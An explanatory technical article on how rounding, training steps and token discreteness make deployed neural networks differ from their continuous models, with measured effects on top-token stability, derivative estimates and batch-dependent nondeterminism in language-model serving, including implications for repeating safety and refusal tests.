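# When continuous models of neural networks are valid for safety analysis, and when they misdescribe the discrete system

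## How a deployed network differs from its continuous model

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplications, additions and a few simple curved functions. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular input. Researchers usually describe a network as a function on the real numbers, which form an unbroken line where another number always lies between any two. This continuous description lets them use calculus and geometry to take derivatives of the output, measure distances between inputs and treat training as a smooth path. Much AI safety research relies on it, including proofs that no small change to an image can alter its classification.

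No computer runs the continuous model exactly, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers and rounds every result to one of them. Training also proceeds in separate steps, and a language model processes text as a sequence of items from a fixed list. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore treats the network on paper and the network in use as two mathematical objects. The real-valued model, f(x; θ), depends on the input x and the weights θ. The deployed network, r(x; θ, E), also depends on an environment E, which covers the number format, hardware, software optimisations and order of operations. The outputs of f and r generally differ, even for an input that the machine can represent exactly. A safety conclusion about f carries over to r only if the difference is too small to affect it, which someone has to check.

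### Three replacements

An analysis can replace something discrete with something continuous at three points. People often confuse these replacements, although the errors they introduce have different causes and remedies.

One difference is that the continuous model uses exact real numbers where the deployed network uses rounded ones. This affects the weights, the activations and every partial sum. A more precise number format reduces the resulting rounding error.

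Another difference is in training. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights w a short way against the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss L rises fastest. The loss measures how badly the network does on its training data. Each step is w_new = w_old − η∇L(w_old), where η is the learning rate. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, which is the smooth curve dw/dt = −∇L(w). The steps approach this curve as η goes to zero but can leave it altogether when η is large. A more precise number format doesn't remove this difference, because the steps would be finite even with perfect arithmetic.

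The remaining replacement concerns the input of a language model. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, write a language model as a map from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary. The model first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. Everything after the look-up is a function on vectors, which an analyst can evaluate at any vector, but a user who types text can supply only vectors from the table. With a vocabulary of, say, 100,000 tokens, each position in the text can take only 100,000 points in a space of perhaps several thousand dimensions, so a claim about all the points near one of them may cover points that no text can produce.

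Images differ somewhat from text. In *Induced Numerical Instability*, Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026) study models that take an image together with a text prompt. They search for damaging changes only to the image, because they expect the look-up to limit how far errors can spread from the text.

A single analysis can make more than one of these replacements. Suppose a researcher searches for a harmful prompt by varying an input vector continuously, and finds a vector that makes the model misbehave. Even if tests show that rounding hardly affects the result, the researcher still wouldn't know whether any text produces that vector.

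### How a computer stores a real number

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a significand and an exponent, as in scientific notation but with powers of two, so 6.5 is 1.625 × 2². The format fixes how many bits the significand and the exponent have. Except in the very smallest numbers, the significand always begins with a 1, so the machine doesn't need to store that bit. In bf16, a 16-bit format now common in language models, the fraction after the leading 1 has seven bits, which gives 2⁷ = 128 evenly spaced values from 1 up to, but not including, 2. The bit counts in the table below appear in RISC-V's *"BF16" Extensions for BFloat16-precision Floating-Point*, a processor specification, and the spacing follows from them.

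| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Spacing between 1 and 2 | Largest relative rounding error (u) | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0078 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0039 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.00049 | 6.6 × 10⁴ |
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 2⁻²³ ≈ 0.00000012 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00000006 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp64 | 11 | 52 | 2⁻⁵² ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

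The spacing between floating-point numbers doubles at every power of two, as Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *Floating-point arithmetic*. In bf16, for example, 65280, 65536 and 66048 are consecutive numbers, so the gap is 256 just below 65536 and 512 just above it (Higham 2020, *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic*). The format contains only about 65,000 numbers.

Rounding to the nearest representable number moves a value by at most half the local spacing. For example, the nearest bf16 number to a weight of 0.1 is 0.10009765625, which is about 0.1% too high. Every real number between roughly 0.09985 and 0.10034 is stored as that same value, and this interval is called the value's rounding cell. Two real-valued models whose weights fall in the same cells become the same network once stored.

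The half-spacing rule gives a bound for single operations. If fl(a + b) is the machine's result for a + b, then

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), with δ no larger in size than u,

and the same holds for subtraction, multiplication and division. The bound has conditions. It fails when a result is too large for the format, in which case the machine usually returns infinity, and for products and quotients it can fail when the result is extremely small. Boldo and colleagues point out that such failures are relatively rare in fp64 but can come very quickly in small formats. The bound also presupposes hardware that rounds each operation correctly, as the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic requires. In 2023 the same survey described machine-learning processor cores as nowhere near compliance, often without clear documentation of what their arithmetic does. An analyst who applies the bound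 to such a chip is making an assumption that needs a test.

A "bf16 model" also uses more than one number format. Budzinskiy and colleagues distinguish four precisions in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models: one for the numbers that enter a matrix multiplication, one for the running total inside it, one for the vector to which each layer adds its result, and one for the nonlinear functions. The numbers entering the multiplication can be coarse, particularly after quantisation, which stores weights in perhaps 8 or 4 bits. The running total usually needs finer precision because of how rounded additions behave.

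### Why the order of additions matters

Floating-point addition rounds its results, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), although the two are always equal for real numbers. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, evaluated from left to right, gives 0 in fp32 and 1 in fp64. The spacing between fp32 numbers just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 is 2, so 16,777,217 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the default rule for ties rounds it to 16,777,216, whereas fp64 can represent 16,777,217 exactly. Szász and colleagues use this sum to show the effect of precision. Reordering it as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in fp32, because the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added. The same error occurs with much smaller numbers in bf16, where 256 + 1 − 256 gives 0.

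Most of a network's computation consists of sums of this kind. To compute each activation, the program first multiplies weights by incoming values and adds the products, which may number in the thousands. Parallel hardware splits this sum into parts and combines the partial totals. The grouping can depend on the software and the chip, and it sometimes changes from one run to the next. When the order can vary, Szász and colleagues define the deployed network's output as the set of all results that the possible orders would produce, whereas the real-valued model has one output per input.

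How far can the sum drift? *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the results of floating-point networks, derives the classical answer from the bound on single operations. For n terms added one after another, the error is at most γ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, where

γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u), provided that (n − 1)u is below 1.

For 4,096 terms in fp32, γ is about 0.00024. In bf16, the formula's condition fails at 257 terms, and beyond that the formula guarantees nothing. Hardware designers therefore have good reason to keep the running total in a more precise format than the stored weights. The formula assumes that every rounding error pushes in the same direction. *TAO* also gives a bound that holds with high probability if the errors are independent and average out to zero. Bounds of this type grow roughly with the square root of n. The errors in a particular network may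 not be independent, so a worst-case guarantee can't rely on such a bound.

### From a rounding error to a changed decision

Rounding error is the difference between the value a program holds and the value exact arithmetic would give. Its effect on the output depends on the function applied next, and that function's condition number measures the effect. *What Is a Condition Number?* (Higham, 2020) defines the condition number as the largest ratio of the relative change in the output to the relative change in the input, in the limit of very small changes. For a function of one variable, this is |x f′(x) / f(x)|.

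A small rounding error in a function's input can cause a much larger relative error in its output. For example, the condition number of log x is 1/|log x|, which is about 100 at x = 1.01. Storing 1.01 in bf16 rounds it to 1.0078125, an error of 0.22 per cent, and this reduces the logarithm from 0.00995 to 0.00778, an error of 22 per cent.

In general, as Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, puts the rule of thumb,

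relative error in the output ≲ condition number × relative rounding error,

where the last factor stands for all the rounding in the calculation, expressed as the smallest change to the input that would have the same effect. (Numerical analysts call this the backward error.) The relation is first-order, meaning that it drops terms in the square of the error, and it needs errors small enough for those terms to be negligible. It is also a ceiling, which a particular calculation may stay well below.

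The condition number of an inner product is the sum of the absolute values of its terms divided by the absolute value of their sum. It is large when big terms of opposite sign nearly cancel. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ it is about 33.6 million. Multiplied by u for fp32, this allows a relative error of about 200 per cent. The actual error is 100 per cent, even though each operation was as accurate as fp32 permits. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to a layered network. The error in each component of a layer's output is proportional to the condition number of its inner product times the condition number of the function applied afterwards, and these products vary widely between components of the same layer. The paper uses this variation to reduce computation, by computing every component in low precision and then recomputing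 only the badly conditioned ones in higher precision. For safety analysis, the variation means that an average error over a layer can hide a few components with much larger errors.

Higher precision reduces rounding error but does not change the condition number. Wong and colleagues distinguish instability at the implementation level, which comes from rounding, from instability at the function level, which the condition number measures. They illustrate function-level instability with a tiny two-layer network whose output changes by about eight times any small change to one input, regardless of the number format. The real-valued model has the same sensitivity, so a continuous analysis can detect it.

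An error in the output still need not change what the system does. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, and a language model that always takes its likeliest token does the same with tokens. The decision margin is the distance a computed quantity can move before the choice changes; here it is the gap between the two highest scores. If rounding can shift each score by at most e, the choice is secure whenever the gap exceeds 2e. Below that it may or may not flip. Suppose that the two best tokens have scores of 12.40 and 12.35. Between 8 and 16 the spacing in bf16 is 0.0625, and both scores round to 12.375. The program sees a tie, and some rule that has nothing to do with the model's training breaks it. A gap of 2 would have survived easily. (The condition number above is relative and the margin is absolute, so one has to multiply the relative error by the size of the score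 before comparing them.)

### Three questions for a continuous analysis

Such an analysis may treat the numbers, the training steps, the inputs or several of these as continuous. Readers can start by identifying which, because that determines which error to look for and whether a finer number format would help.

How to measure the resulting error depends on its source. Rounding error can be estimated from the condition number, or measured by running the same network in a much more precise number format and comparing the outputs. Measured values for language models usually come from the second method. For training, the error is the distance between the path of actual steps and the flow. For text, it is the distance between the vectors used in the argument and actual token vectors, which may not be small.

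The next question is how much error the conclusion can tolerate, measured in the same units. A proof that the correct class scores at least as high as every other class across a region of inputs allows for rounding only if the proved gap is larger than any change rounding could make to it. An average over many test answers can tolerate a good deal of error, because a few changed answers barely change the average.

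The last two answers depend on the conclusion being drawn as well as on the network. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, in bf16, fp16 and fp32. On the AMC23 mathematics problems, with room for long answers, it scored 62.35, 63.10 and 62.42 per cent respectively. On the harder AIME24 set, the scores ranged from 28.44 to 30.94 per cent, and no format scored highest on every test. The choice of format hardly matters for the conclusion that the model solves about 62 per cent of the AMC23 problems.

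The same team then trained this model further by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to generate well-rewarded answers. For speed, one program generates the answers and another computes the updates. Both use the same weights, and the basic method assumes that they assign the same probability to each answer. In bf16 they round differently, and the discrepancies compound over the tokens of a long answer; in fp16 the mismatch was roughly 24 times smaller. A standard training method in bf16 peaked at 73 per cent accuracy on its training problems in one software framework and 84 per cent in another, and then collapsed. Training in fp16 reached 99 per cent. Training in bf16 could also be stable. One bf16 method that corrected for the mismatch over whole answers did not collapse and reached 95 per cent. Training in bf16 was also stable when the generating program ran in fp32,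 though generation then took nearly three times as long. That result suggests that the collapse was caused by the disagreement between the two programs, which the benchmark scores had not revealed.

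## Comparing rounding error with the decision margin

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, it uses the text so far to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Researchers use the real-valued model to predict which token will score highest, or how fast the output changes as an input vector moves. For the top token, an analyst can easily measure the rounding error and the decision margin that the error has to stay within.

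### The twice-the-error rule

Let z_a be the top token's score in the real-valued model and z_j the score of any rival. Write ẑ_a and ẑ_j for the scores that the deployed network computes, and suppose that rounding moves no score by more than e. In the worst case it lowers the top score by e and raises the rival's by e, so

ẑ_a − ẑ_j ≥ (z_a − e) − (z_j + e) = (z_a − z_j) − 2e.

If the top token leads the second-ranked token by more than 2e, the right-hand side is positive for every other token, so the top token cannot change.

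Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove a slightly sharper version. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their ranking, so they use the span of the errors, which is the largest signed error minus the smallest. The top token stays on top if its lead exceeds the span, which is never more than 2e. A particular rival overtakes it only if the rival's error minus the top token's error is greater than the lead. Errors that push both scores the same way largely cancel.

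Scores of 20.03 and 20.00 tie in bf16, like the 12.40 and 12.35 above, because bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart and both scores round to 20. Rounding to the nearest number never reverses the order of two values, so storing the scores can create a tie but can't put the wrong token ahead. Errors from earlier in the network can put the wrong token ahead, for example by lowering the first score to 19.95 and raising the second to 20.08, which bf16 stores as 20 and 20.125.

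Wu and Xu measured rounding errors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by comparing its scores with those from an fp32 run. They gave it 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and recorded the score of every candidate for the first token of each answer.

| Program | Largest score error, average over prompts | Largest score error on any prompt | Prompts with a changed top token |
|---|---|---|---|
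| fp16 | 0.033 | 0.13 | 3 of 500 |
| bf16, fused attention | 0.26 | 0.80 | 9 of 500 |
| bf16, with weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.97 | 2.3 | 22 of 500 |
| bf16, unfused attention | 2.07 | 14.4 | 37 of 500 |

The median lead was 2.31, and only 39 prompts had a lead below 0.25. Wu and Xu ran five programs in fp16 or in bf16 with fused attention, and in all five, tokens changed only on those 39 prompts. The rule was therefore cautious here, because it requires a lead of 1.6 for an error of 0.80, but no token changed at a lead of 0.25 or more. One reason is that e is the largest error among 152,064 scores, and it may occur on a token whose score was too low to be chosen.

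The last row of the table shows why an analyst has to measure e for the actual program. Attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens, consists of two matrix multiplications with a normalisation between them. Fused software keeps the intermediate matrix in fp32, while the unfused version rounds it to bf16. Both count as "bf16", but the unfused version had errors eight times larger on average and changed the top token on 2.7% of the prompts with a lead of 1 or more. In fp32, the two versions agreed to within 0.0001 on average and always gave the same top token.

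If only the number format changes, the rounding error scales predictably. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Sindiramutty, 2026) reports that score errors measured in six model families were 8 times larger in bf16 than in fp16, and 8,192 times larger in fp16 than in fp32. These ratios equal 2³ and 2¹³, as expected from differences of 3 and 13 significand bits between the formats.

### How the error builds up through the layers

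A transformer carries a vector for each token position through its layers, and each layer adds two updates to it. One comes from attention, which reads stored results for earlier tokens from a memory called the KV cache. The other comes from a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, split the error after the attention update into three parts. Let H be the vector entering the layer, C the cache, F the exact attention update (including the addition to H) and A = F(H, C) the exact result. With hats for the deployed network's values,

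Â − A = [Â − F(Ĥ, Ĉ)] + [F(Ĥ, Ĉ) − F(Ĥ, C)] + [F(Ĥ, C) − F(H, C)].

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is exact. The first bracket is the rounding error made in this step. The second is error from earlier tokens, carried through the cache, and the third is error from earlier layers. The feed-forward update has no cache term.

Only the new rounding depends on how the machine does its arithmetic in this step. The other two brackets apply the exact function to slightly wrong inputs, so the real-valued model's sensitivity determines their size. Budzinskiy and colleagues derive formal bounds for a whole transformer that have a similar structure, with local rounding added to inherited error times a condition number. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) bounds the rounding error in the attention scores, and this bound grows with the size of the vectors being compared. The softmax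 function, which turns those scores into weights that sum to one, then passes on at most half of the error, to first order. Large vectors are therefore more likely than the softmax to cause large errors.

Zhu and colleagues measured how rounding error builds up in five models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They fed the same tokens to a low-precision run and an fp32 reference run, so that the two couldn't diverge because of a changed token. In Qwen3-14B in bf16, the mean squared error grew roughly exponentially with depth, and some layers contributed far more than others. They attribute the growth to error being magnified from layer to layer. But they measured absolute error, which would also grow if activations were larger in later layers, and their own method of attributing the error assumes that the size of the activations largely determines the error in each update.

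They also traced where the new rounding comes from. A GPU runs a network as a series of small programs called kernels. They found from the machine instructions that most kernels do their internal arithmetic in fp32 and round to bf16 only when they write the result to memory. That final rounding accounted for nearly all the new error, except in attention, where some kernels also round partway through. This agrees with what Wu and Xu found for unfused attention.

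Zhu and colleagues ran 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems and counted the final answers that differed from the fp32 reference. The error column below is the square root of their published mean squared error, measured just before the model computes the scores. TF32 is an Nvidia format with the range of fp32 but only 10 stored significand bits. HEAL, Zhu and colleagues' own method, approximates fp32 by combining pairs of fp16 numbers.

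| Format | Error, Qwen3-14B | Changed answers, Qwen3-14B | Changed answers, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.036 | 8.03% | 8.0–16.5% |
| fp16 | 0.0051 | 3.84% | 3.8–6.0% |
| TF32 | 0.0035 | 2.11% | 2.0–3.8% |
| HEAL | 0.00011 | 0.07% | 0.06–0.10% |
| fp32 | 0.000013 | 0.01% | 0.00–0.01% |

In these figures, the number of changed answers seems to fall roughly in proportion to the error, whereas the paper describes a threshold below which errors are harmless. From fp16 to HEAL, the error falls by a factor of about 45 and the changed answers by about 55. One would expect this if some leads are always close to zero, because a smaller error then puts fewer of them at risk but never removes the risk entirely. The step from bf16 to fp16 doesn't fit, since the error falls sevenfold and the changed answers only by half. Many of the changes, especially in the more precise formats, came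 from questions where the model's reasoning went back and forth between options, so the percentages also depend on the choice of questions.

### Choosing a step size for a derivative

A derivative is harder to estimate than a top token. The usual method moves the input by a small step h, measures the change in the output and divides by h. Suppose that the program's output differs from the exact f(x) by at most ρ, and that the second derivative of f is at most M in size. Then

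(computed change) / h = f′(x) + curvature error + rounding error,

where the curvature error is at most Mh/2 and the rounding error at most 2ρ/h. A smaller step reduces the curvature error but increases the rounding error. The sum of the two bounds is smallest at h = 2√(ρ/M), where it equals 2√(ρM).

This example assumes an output near 1, M = 1, and rounding only in the final result. In fp32, ρ is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the best step is about 0.0005 and the slope estimate is accurate to within about 0.0005. With a step of 10⁻¹⁰, rounding alone could add 1,200 to the estimate. In bf16, the best step is 0.125, and the estimate may still be off by 0.125.

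Very small steps also fail when x + h lies in the same rounding cell as x, because the program receives the same input twice and the estimated slope is exactly zero. At such scales the deployed network is piecewise constant. The estimate is zero on a flat part and very large across a jump, and neither value measures the slope of f.

A simple check is to repeat the estimate with several step sizes and look for a range over which it stays roughly constant. If no such range exists, the computation needs a more precise format. Automatic differentiation, which training software uses to compute gradients, avoids dividing by h because it applies the chain rule to each operation. It still rounds, and it estimates the slope of the real-valued model, so the result describes the deployed network only for input changes large enough to cross many stairs.

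### Are language models numerically chaotic?

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) argues that rounding makes language models chaotic. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 prompts from TruthfulQA and 100 from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and GPT-OSS-20B on 10 prompts from each. Most of the experiments used fp32. The researchers added a tiny vector to the input's embedding (the vectors looked up for its tokens) and recorded the change in the final vector, from which the model computes its scores. They divide the behaviour into three regimes according to the size of the added vector.

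- **Constant:** the smallest additions leave the output identical to the last bit.
- **Chaotic:** slightly larger ones make the output jump, and rounding determines the size of the jump.
- **Signal-dominated:** larger ones outweigh the rounding, and the output responds to the real change in the input.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the real-valued model magnifies a perturbation by a factor of 615 in its most sensitive direction and by almost nothing in its least sensitive one. The deployed network broadly followed that ranking of directions for perturbations of length 0.1. At 10⁻¹⁰ the ranking disappeared, and every direction tested gave similar growth. On average, the output first changed at a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁰, whatever the direction. In one plane the threshold ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, a factor of about four rather than the "four orders of magnitude" stated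 in the text. Rounding plausibly explains these results. Among thousands of stored numbers, a few will lie close to the edge of their rounding cells, so a tiny perturbation in almost any direction moves one of them across. The same pattern appeared at larger perturbations in bf16 and smaller ones in fp64, as the spacing of those formats would suggest.

In a sweep of very small steps, the researchers divided each change in the final vector by the size of the step. The median ratio was zero in all four combinations of model and prompt set, while the mean ranged from 263,000 to 8.84 million. Most steps stayed on a flat part of the staircase and changed nothing, but a few crossed a jump. Even a jump of 0.0001 across a step of 10⁻¹¹ gives a ratio of 10 million.

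Although the ratios were in the millions, the output hardly moved in absolute terms. Over a whole sweep, the final vector moved by at most 0.0146, and by less than 0.0004 in three of the four combinations. In those three, the top token's mean lead and minimum lead agreed to four decimal places. In the fourth, Llama on TruthfulQA, the mean lead was 0.54 and the minimum was 0.50.

Tokens did change in a separate experiment. The researchers constructed an input at which the two highest scores were almost equal, then varied it over a grid with steps of 10⁻¹⁰, up to 10⁻⁸ from the centre along either axis. The top-scoring token differed in about 16% of pairs of adjacent grid cells, and the cells formed about 800 separate regions, each with a single top-scoring token. This shows that a boundary which is smooth in the real-valued model can be ragged in the deployed network. The experiment doesn't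 measure how often ordinary prompts land near such a boundary, because the researchers constructed the input to be nearly tied.

Editing a text cannot make a change that small. The vocabulary table of Llama-3.1 is distributed in bf16, where neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. Two token vectors that differed by one such gap in a single entry would still be thousands of times further apart than 10⁻⁸, and the same token always has the same vector. Differences this small do arise inside the network when software adds numbers in another order, so the experiment is more relevant to variation between servers and runs than to a user's choice of words. The paper also attributes failure rates of 23 to 31%, which others have reported for systems of several cooperating models, to such effects, but it includes no test of such a system.

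Averaging approximately recovered the real-valued model's slope from the rounding noise, which also counts against a strong reading of "chaos". A single estimate of the network's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction was above 900, when the true value was 615. Averaging over 10 slightly shifted inputs brought the estimate to about 600, and it stayed there with 100. The experiments do establish that the deployed network has a smallest meaningful step, and that derivative estimates and local maps made below that scale describe its rounding arithmetic.

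### Prompts with a clear lead

For most next-token predictions, the lead is far larger than the error. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured the lead at 18,689 positions in text that the small model Qwen3-0.6B generated in bf16. The median lead was 3.12. At 8.1% of positions it was 0.25 or less, and at 1.5% the two top scores were exactly equal. They then generated the same texts in ways that are mathematically equivalent but round differently. The text diverged in 296 cases, and the lead at the first differing token never exceeded 0.375. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports the same pattern across number formats. Measured internal error was similar for prompts that diverged and prompts that did not, but the lead differed by orders of magnitude.

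An analyst who can't run every prompt in high precision can estimate the error from a sample. Khan and Kumar R measured how far rounding could raise a rival relative to the top token, and took the 99th percentile over 42 prompts, 0.375, as their limit. This measure already combines the errors in both scores, so one compares it directly with the lead, without doubling it. On 138 other prompts, some from quite different question sets, the rounding effect exceeded the limit at only 0.6% of positions, and none of the 309 changed tokens had a lead above the limit. The result is statistical and covers one small model on one GPU, but the procedure takes little effort to repeat elsewhere.

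A clear lead at one token doesn't prevent changes elsewhere in the answer. If 8% of positions have a lead of 0.25 or less, a 100-token text contains about eight such positions, and a change at any one can alter everything after it. Training can widen the leads only to some extent. Sindiramutty fine-tuned a model with a penalty on any lead below twice the measured noise, which cut token changes by 35% but lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining changes still occurred at a median lead of 0.125.

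Some systems draw the next token at random according to its probability, so there is no lead to compare with the error. Wu and Xu prove that rounding can change the probability of any set of tokens by at most e/(2T), where the temperature T controls how random the choice is. With fused bf16 attention and T = 1, the bound is about 0.13 for an average prompt, and the largest change they measured averaged about 0.01. A change of that size would not undermine a claim that a model produces some kind of token about 30% of the time, but it might undermine a claim that the model does so less than once in a million draws.

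Safety tests often concentrate on borderline requests, where a model is close to undecided between refusing and complying. The analyst should measure the lead on the test prompts themselves, because the average lead over ordinary prompts is a poor guide to it. An adversary can also choose inputs that increase the numerical error, as the image changes found by Wong and colleagues did, so e measured on ordinary inputs is not an upper limit for adversarial ones. Higher precision gave little protection in their tests. On one image-captioning set, the altered images reduced a model's score from about 1.25 to 0.91 in bf16, fp16 and fp32, which suggests that most of the damage came from the sensitivity of the function rather than from rounding.

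## Repeating safety tests across runs and servers

Suppose a tester sends a harmful request to a model and the model refuses. The tester used greedy decoding, which always picks the top-scoring token instead of sampling at random. For the real-valued model, one such test is enough to establish the response to that request, because the same text always produces the same scores. But a deployed service can answer the same request differently an hour later, even though nobody has changed the weights, the prompt or the settings.

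### How other users' requests change an answer

A server handles many users' requests in a batch because a GPU can apply the same weights to the whole group far faster than to each request in turn. The requests in a batch affect one another's numerical results even though they are mathematically independent, as Horace He explained in September 2025 in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

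How the software divides each sum depends partly on the batch size. With many requests, every GPU core can compute whole sums. With few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum across cores and adds the partial totals at the end. Grouping the additions differently changes the rounding, which can swap the top two tokens when they are nearly tied. The two runs then continue from different texts and may never match again.

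Thinking Machines Lab prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times using greedy decoding and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless, but a difference at the start of a refusal might cause harm.

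A server can give a user different answers to the same request because the other requests it receives keep changing. If it receives exactly the same set of requests, it returns the same answers. An older explanation, given in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and therefore add numbers in an unpredictable order. The Thinking Machines post quotes this explanation and rejects it as incomplete, because no operation in a language model's forward pass depends on which core finishes first. A GPU that repeats the same bf16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns identical bits each time.

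A tester who sends one prompt 50 times to an otherwise idle server may get 50 identical refusals. These count as a single observation, because the program did the same arithmetic every time, and the tester still doesn't know how the model would respond to that prompt when the server is busy.

### Batch invariance and its cost

One remedy is to make the arithmetic for each request independent of the batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, define this property formally. In slightly simplified notation, let F(x, s, D, B) be the output for prompt x and random seed s, where D stands for the model, software, hardware and fixed settings, and B for the state of the batch. The system is batch-invariant if

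F(x, s, D, B) = F(x, s, D, B′) for all B and B′,

down to the last bit. B covers more than the number of other requests. It includes the request's place in the batch and whether the server already holds part of the prompt in its cache from an earlier request. A server reads the tokens of a prompt together but generates an answer one token at a time, and the two modes can group the same sum differently. Sending a prompt a second time may therefore change the rounding even on an idle machine, because the cache is now full.

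Thinking Machines Lab achieved batch invariance by fixing the order of additions in the three kinds of operation that sum many numbers (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention). Attention was the hardest to fix. Fast software divides the stored tokens into as many parts as will keep the GPU busy, for example four parts of 250 for 1,000 tokens. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part instead, which gives three parts of 256 and one of 232 whatever else the server is doing. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

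Making outputs repeatable slows the model down. In the original demonstration, 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-weight model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with improved attention. The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have deterministic modes, but Xin and colleagues found that these take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. *Detent* took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels that are individually batch-invariant and fixes the choice between them, so the batch can't affect which one runs.

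A faster approach is to keep the batch's shape constant. *CoRun* (2026) distinguishes batch invariance from position invariance, which means that a request's result doesn't depend on its place in the batch or on the content of the other requests, as long as the batch's shape stays the same. Kernels with only this weaker property give repeatable answers if the server pads each batch to a standard shape. In *BlockLock* (2026), fixing the batch in a similar way added 5.4 to 6.9% to the response time in tests with batches of four, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant kernels more than doubled it.

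Few services seem to accept even this slowdown. In the tests reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a deterministic answer forced its whole batch through slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Turning it on for a safety test lets others reproduce the result, but the result describes the program that users get only if the service also has it on.

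Batch invariance also holds only for a given D. It may not hold for a different GPU model, a different number of GPUs or the next software version.

### How far scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured how such changes affect benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for one model trained to reason at length and one ordinary model.

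| Model | Test | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. If each answer were decided by a coin toss, the score's standard deviation would be 9.1 points, and the reasoning model's spread in bf16 was about that large. A greedy run of a model that writes thousands of tokens is therefore about as unreliable on this test as a single random draw, even though nothing in the procedure is random. The same model's score varied by only about a point on the 500 problems of MATH500.

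The individual answers varied far more than the MATH500 score suggests. In bf16, the reasoning model's text diverged between set-ups on over 90% of those problems, against 2.2% in fp32. The texts diverged where two candidates for the next token were nearly tied. In one example, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Most of the diverging texts must have led to equally good answers, or the accuracy would have moved more. Xin and colleagues similarly found that changing only the load on a server running SGLang changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

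Running everything in fp32 roughly doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in bf16 and converting them to fp32 just before each multiplication. Their method kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full fp32. Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip, but unlike batch invariance, it doesn't guarantee identical output.

### Refusals under different batches

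Mathematics scores don't measure whether refusals also flip. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested this by running each prompt under two or more batch conditions and comparing the answers' labels. The prompts included harmful requests and, as a control, ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Without the control, a tester could mistake general instability for a weakness in refusals. All the tests used greedy decoding.

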